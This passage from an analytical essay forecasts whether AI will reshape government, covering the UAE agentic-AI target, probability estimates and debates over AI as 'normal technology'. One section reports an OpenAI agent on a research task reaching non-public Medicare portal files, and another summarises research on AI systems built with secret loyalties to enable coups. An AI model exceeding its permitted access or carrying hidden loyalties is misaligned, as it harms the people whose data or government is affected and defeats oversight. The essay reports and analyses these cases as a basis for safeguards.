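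Even the £1.7 billion would not automatically reach the Treasury. A department can do without one person only if seventeen people who do the same kind of work each save 26 minutes a day. Otherwise it can only use the time for more or better work, which may be worthwhile but does not reduce spending. A minister could test the estimate by choosing ten services, publishing what each costs per case, and publishing the same figure two years later, with the cost of software and extra staff included.

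### Half of the Emirates' federal government

The United Arab Emirates made the boldest of the four forecasts. After a cabinet meeting on 23 April 2026, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors and services would move within two years to *agentic AI*, meaning AI that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The official statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, refers to "autonomous execution and decision-making" and says the government will assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt agentic AI.

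Since then, officials and reporters have described the target differently, and many have repeated "within two years" as though the period were starting again.

| Date in 2026 | Half of what | Deadline if the two years start that day |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Sectors and services | April 2028 |
| 12 May | Processes and services | May 2028 |
| 19 June | Operations, procedures and services | June 2028 |
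| 10 August | Operations, services and tasks | August 2028 |
| 14 October | Federal services | October 2028 |
| 27 November | Sectors, services and processes | November 2028 |

The May wording comes from Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), the June wording from Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026), and the August wording from *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In October the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, spoke only of services and of "the coming two years", according to Khalil's *عمر العلماء* (خليل, 2026). The November wording comes from Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap*, which dates the target to April. April seems the right starting point, since the first statement called two years the project's "defined timeline".

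The result could depend on which unit is counted. Imagine a ministry with 100 services and 100,000 requests a year, of which ten popular services receive 90,000. If it converts those ten, AI handles 90 per cent of requests but only 10 per cent of services. If it converts fifty of the least used instead, AI handles half of the services but only about 6 per cent of requests. "Sectors" is an even looser unit, because a sector might count as converted once a single agent is working in it.

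What counts as conversion is just as unclear. The plan in April was for the agents to act and decide by themselves. By late November, Ata described the target in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* as a move to models "supported by" agentic AI. An official who asks an AI to summarise a file before deciding would meet the November target but not the April one.

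The project has moved quickly, though most of the work so far has been preparation. In May the cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase and a plan to train 80,000 federal employees (Dubai Media Office). The government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. In June it started ninety-day sprints in which fifty federal bodies would build their own agents. By September it had finished surveying its services and cleared the project for implementation, according to Middle East AI News, a newsletter that relies on government announcements.

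On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared technical system on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. It also reviewed plans for Mira, an assistant that will let people request federal services in ordinary language from March 2027. The newspaper البيان (Al Bayan), in *محمد بن راشد* (2026), reports this but gives no figure for the share of government converted so far. Almost a third of the two years had passed by early December.

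The strategy's other targets vary in quality. Anyone could check the target of halving the time that government operations take if the government published the current times. The target of improving the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90 per cent is less clear. If 80 per cent of decisions are correct now, a 90 per cent increase would take accuracy past 100 per cent. The target may instead mean removing 90 per cent of the errors, which would leave 2 wrong decisions in every 100 instead of 20. That would be a remarkable achievement, but it is a claim about judgement, and such claims failed in every earlier case.

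Several things favour the forecast. The federal government is small, it already has a national digital identity system, and its April package included a policy of collecting data once and sharing it between offices. Estonia's family benefits worked largely because the state already held the information it needed to apply its rules. Managers who might otherwise resist also know their superiors will judge them on adoption.

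That pressure has a drawback, because the people assessed on conversion will probably also report it. Soviet ministries under similar orders relabelled their own designs with the name of the approved factory system. On 3 December 2026 Dubai's electricity and water authority announced that it had made all 21 of its services agentic in five months (Emirates 24|7's *DEWA transforms 100% of services into agentic AI-powered services in five months* (2026)). The authority belongs to the emirate, so these services do not count towards the federal half. They may work very well, but the announcement shows how fast an organisation can reach 100 per cent when it judges for itself which services qualify.

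Al Olama has described a federal "control tower" that records what each agent does and how it decides, so that staff and other AI systems can audit the agents. The same records would show what share of cases an agent completed without an official, and how often someone later corrected the result.

### Putting a probability on April 2028

A forecaster first has to choose a criterion. A fairly strict one would be that by 23 April 2028, in at least half of the services on a published federal list, an AI agent handles most ordinary cases from request to result without an official. Three things have to happen for this criterion to be met, and the forecaster gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened. The probabilities here are illustrative.

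- The project keeps its money and political support until the deadline: 0.9.
- At least half of the services have a working agent by then: 0.7.
- Those agents complete most ordinary cases by themselves: 0.5.

The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.32. Other criteria give very different answers.

| What would count as success | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The strict criterion, plus an outside audit finding decisions at least as accurate as before | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.13 |
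| The strict criterion | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.32 |
| The strict criterion, with a deadline of November 2028 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Half of the services have a working agent, whatever officials still do | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| The government announces that it has reached half, by its own definition | 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.86 |

Two people could therefore agree about everything that will happen in the Emirates and still give this forecast a 13 per cent and an 86 per cent chance, if they used different criteria for whether it had come true. Anyone who quotes a probability for the forecast should also state the criterion.

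The figure of 0.32 is rough. If each of the three probabilities is 0.1 too high, the true answer is 0.19, and if each is 0.1 too low, it is 0.48. Multiplying probabilities can also make almost anything look unlikely, because ten steps with a 90 per cent chance each have only a 35 per cent chance of all happening. The usual mistake is to treat the steps as independent. A government that has kept the project funded and put agents into half of its services has probably also solved many of the problems that would stop those agents from finishing cases, so the third probability should be higher than it would be for a government chosen at random.

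The earlier cases provide a base rate as a rough check. Excluding those by sceptics, nine of their schedule claims could be scored, and two of the nine (22 per cent) came true on time. Raising that rate somewhat, for a small government with good data and much better software, gives about the same probability as the chain. But nine claims are a very small sample, and as Congress's target for electronic tax returns shows, missing April 2028 would not mean that the services never change.

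The second and third numbers should both go up if the government publishes a list of services in April 2027 and its records show agents completing most ordinary cases in a quarter of those services. They should hardly change in response to more partners, workshops or awards.

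## Whether AI breaks the pattern

The estimate of about one in three for the Emirates is based partly on the record of telegraphs, mainframes and matching programs. If AI differs from those technologies in the ways that made earlier forecasts fail, the estimate is too low. People who think AI does differ have good arguments about what it can do, what it can find out and whom it can replace.

### Work that used to need an official

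Current AI can read a claimant's letter, look up the rule, draft a decision and enter it in the records, whereas the telegraph carried messages that people had written and Robodebt's software divided one number by another. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and testing software among the model's uses. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the model scored 72.6 per cent and took roughly forty minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent and about seventy-five minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

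This changes which tasks count as capacity and which as judgement. In 1965 no computer could read a disabled veteran's medical file, so an official had to judge whether it met the rules. If software can now make that judgement as reliably as a good official, the forecast that it will do so in a government office is mostly a claim about capacity, and all such claims in the seven cases came true in some form. Choosing between paying for vaccinations and paying for schools is still a matter of judgement, because no file contains the answer.

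AI's abilities have also grown faster than many people expected. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI, the best score in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to a report in the newsletter Latent Space on the day the model launched. Treating the 2025 score as a permanent limit would have repeated the sceptics' usual mistake.

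*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that although the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI belongs with the technologies of the past. That is correct, and anyone who wants to forecast AI from past technologies needs a better reason than gradual early effects.

One such reason comes from forecasts about AI itself. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published an essay on what AI would look like by 2026. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025) calls the essay's technical predictions "eerily accurate" but says its predictions about society did not even get the direction right overall. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Kokotajlo conceded this point, though they disagree with him about most things. One forecaster is not much evidence, but nobody can dismiss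 this example as being about an older machine, and it shows the same split between capacity and everything else.

### From test scores to office work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that ordinary test scores can mislead because test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train their models for the test, and many tests compare a model with earlier models instead of with people. So they gave the models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard they expect of human work. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average.

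In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of both. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month, so the result may not hold for long. It also comes from a small research organisation whose tasks vary a good deal. Many tax office cases are more alike, and AI may already handle those better.

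If agents decided a million benefit claims and got 97.6 per cent of them right, 24,000 people would still receive a wrong decision, and the government would have to find those mistakes. Officials might do worse. If they got 5 per cent wrong, the agents would cut the errors by more than half, and refusing to use the agents would harm people too. But it matters who the 24,000 are. If most of them have irregular earnings, the same people will lose every year, as they did under Robodebt, and the high average accuracy will not show it.

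### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for forecasting AI from the record of earlier technologies in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They consider AI important and compare it to electricity, but they argue that a new ability has to pass through several stages before it changes society. Developers turn a model into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt to it. A better model does little to speed up the later stages. They give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century although everyone can see the harm the delay does. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades.

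A good reply is that AI can write the new procedures, convert the old records and help train the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reform takes five years: two for software, records and training, and three for legislation, consultation and court challenges. If AI does the first part in a tenth of the time, the reform takes 3.2 years. That is a large improvement, but no AI could bring the total below three years unless legislators and judges agreed to change how they work.

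The adoption figures partly support each side. Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* cites a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024, a faster start than the personal computer or the internet had. Change at work has been slower. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53 per cent of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. In December, *Fortune* reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses used it. These surveys also count light users, so an official who has AI shorten a memo is a user even if the ministry works exactly as it did before.

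The record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about the speed of social change better than their doubt about AI's capacity. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The seven cases include four sceptical forecasts about capacity, and all four were wrong. The doubt about the speed of social change is much closer to the sceptical forecasts that proved right, and AI becoming a superb forecaster next year would not refute it.

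Almost nothing that happens next year could disprove Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology, which is a weakness. They write that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt their view, because they never assumed that capabilities would stop improving. According to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan did once say that his assessment would change significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. GPT-6 Astra does much of what such an assistant would do, but it scored 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use, which may or may not count as working, so both sides can say that the evidence favours them.

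### Knowledge that planners could not collect

Hayek's knowledge problem was the best objection to Lange's computer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection because it can turn what people know from experience into data that anyone can copy, and can process far more information than managers at a head office could.

In one model, a company has a headquarters and local managers, each running something like a café. A manager who owns the café keeps the benefit of learning what the neighbours like, even after falling out with headquarters. If headquarters owns every café, it can coordinate them, but the managers have less reason to learn. As long as the manager's knowledge can't be transferred, headquarters gains nothing by owning the café, so the manager should own it, as Hayek concluded. Once AI can copy that knowledge, headquarters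 can own both the café and the knowledge, and central control may produce more.

Whether it does depends on two numbers. Let *λ* be how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs the cafés together, and *α* the share of a café's value that a manager could produce without headquarters. There are *N* cafés, and headquarters can keep track of *K* of them. If all the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

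*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and *α* is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only ten, coordination has to make effort about twelve times as valuable before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a gain of about 20 per cent is enough. Central ownership can also be better below these thresholds, so falling short of them doesn't mean that local ownership is better.

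Their evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a system to direct when each store mixed dough and handed out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each one stocked. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40. But concentration can have other causes, and most of the change came before current AI. Walmart also buys and sells at prices set partly by its rivals, and its customers can go elsewhere. A planner who had abolished the market would have no rivals' prices to go by and no customers who could leave.

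Goldfarb points out that the model could also imply the opposite. Much of what a franchise knows about marketing and supply sits at headquarters, while the local routine is already in a manual. AI could give a restaurant owner the skills of a head office, and the owner might then leave the chain. Goldfarb also questions drawing conclusions about Hayek and command economies from a model of a company. *Economic institutions of artificial intelligence* goes further and argues that AI does not make central planning viable for either a state or a company.

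Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will be hard to copy, especially about rare cases, and that laws or preferences may keep people in charge. They expect less knowledge to be hard to copy as AI improves. That follows from their premise that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, but a reader who doubts the premise has less reason to accept the conclusion.

They barely address people who want to hide information from headquarters. The invented cement kiln in the Chilean example could produce 100 tonnes a day. If a central AI reads the output from a meter, the managers can no longer misreport it. But they can run the kiln at 90 tonnes a day for a year, and the AI will wrongly conclude from accurate readings that 90 is the maximum. They have a reason to do this whenever a month of high output leads to a higher target. The AI could compare the kiln with similar ones or order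 a test at full power, and the managers could use their own AI to write a convincing technical excuse. Both sides would have better tools than in 1972, and nobody yet knows which side would gain more.

### Officials who cannot refuse

Even dictators have needed soldiers to obey orders and civil servants to carry out policy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than people could remove this need. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty and sell them to an army. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, develop weapons and break into computers.

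If rulers could replace officials with loyal AI, they would remove one of the main reasons that old forecasts about the structure of government failed. Soviet ministries could stall Glushkov's network because nobody could run the economy without them. Sultan Abdülhamid II needed human telegraph clerks, and a former clerk helped overthrow him. A loyal AI would not join a conspiracy, leak a document or stall a plan by asking for another review.

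This would support the reinforcement thesis, because the AI would strengthen people who were already in charge. An American mayor who gained power from a new computer system in the 1970s still depended on staff who could delay or resign, which limited the gain. A mayor with staff who could do neither would gain more. The argument is therefore a reason to expect more reorganisation than the record suggests, but not to expect that ordinary citizens or junior officials will benefit. Secretly loyal systems are an exception, because power would pass from the government that chose them to the company that built them.

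The record offers some reassurance. While a ruler is installing the AI, the officials it will replace still control the data, budgets and passwords, and they could resist as the Soviet ministries did. The people who maintain the AI would also become hard to replace, at least until AI could maintain itself. Finally, this forecast predicts a structural change without giving a date, and forecasts of that type have a poor record, whether the forecaster was hopeful or alarmed.

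However, a coup in an established democracy would be so hard to reverse that even a small chance of one justifies some precautions. Davidson and colleagues recommend that outsiders audit AI systems for hidden loyalties, that developers enforce rules against helping with a coup, and that governments buy AI for critical work from several suppliers. These measures are a small burden compared with the danger, and using several suppliers would be sensible even without the risk of a coup.

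### Failures without a precedent

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task gained access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). Some of the files were not public (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

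Nothing like this happened in the seven cases. Robodebt did great harm, but its software worked as officials had specified, and the department that owned it could switch it off. No Australian official had chosen the OpenAI agent, which had a research task. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that holds here. But the people who deployed the agent were outside the government, so the government's own caution gave it little protection. A ministry that adopts AI slowly and carefully can still be harmed by AI that somebody else is using.

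Albanese called the direct effects minor, and one breach is weak evidence that governments will lose control of their systems. Part of the failure was also familiar slowness, and not all of it was OpenAI's. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

AI that gives good advice may cause a slower kind of failure. The economist Daron Acemoglu suggested in an article about Hayek that AI might have changed the case against central planning (Acemoglu (2023)), but a model he later developed with two colleagues shows a danger in relying on AI. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026)) assumes that a person who works out what to do in one situation also adds a little to what everyone knows. In the model, when an AI agent recommends what to do, fewer people make that effort, and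 shared knowledge stops growing or even shrinks.

For example, suppose a benefits officer used to notice when the rules didn't clearly cover a new kind of contract, and told colleagues. If an agent now handles those cases, the office may never learn about the problem, and the agent's next version will have less human experience to learn from. This is a theoretical result, and AI that discovers things for itself could offset it. But if the headquarters Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe copied its managers' knowledge once and then gave nobody a reason to acquire more, that knowledge could become outdated.

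### Observations that would favour each side

A forecaster who is unsure whether AI belongs in the old reference class can average the probabilities for the two cases, weighting each by how likely it is. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a claim about structure or judgement has a 10 per cent chance of coming true if AI follows the old pattern and a 50 per cent chance if it does not. A forecaster who sees a 30 per cent chance that AI breaks the pattern should give the claim 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50, or 22 per cent. One who sees an 80 per cent chance should give it 42 per cent.

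Both of them should then update on new evidence. If something happens that is four times as likely when AI breaks the pattern as when it doesn't, the first person's odds that AI breaks the pattern go from 3:7 to 12:7, or from 30 to about 63 per cent. The probability of the claim itself rises from 22 to 35 per cent. The observations below could be evidence of roughly that strength if they came by the end of 2029.

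| Question | Favours a new pattern | Favours the old pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Are the decisions better? | Outside auditors recheck random cases that agents decided alone and find clearly fewer errors than officials made | They find as many errors, or governments refuse to publish a sample |
| Do offices change? | Ministries with agents close or merge far more offices than similar ministries without them | They keep the same offices and layers of managers, with agents added |
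| Can the centre know enough? | A central AI sets better targets than local managers, even after the managers know that its figures affect their budgets | Its advantage disappears once they know |
| Can officials still refuse? | Staff decline to carry out a major order, and agents carry it out | The order stalls until the staff agree |
| Has daily work changed? | More than half of American employees use AI every day | Fewer than 30 per cent do |

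The table omits new records in mathematics because both sides expect them. A model that met Epoch's employee standard on every task would matter more, since it would remove one explanation for slow change. If ministries still worked the same way two or three years later, the case for the old pattern would be stronger.
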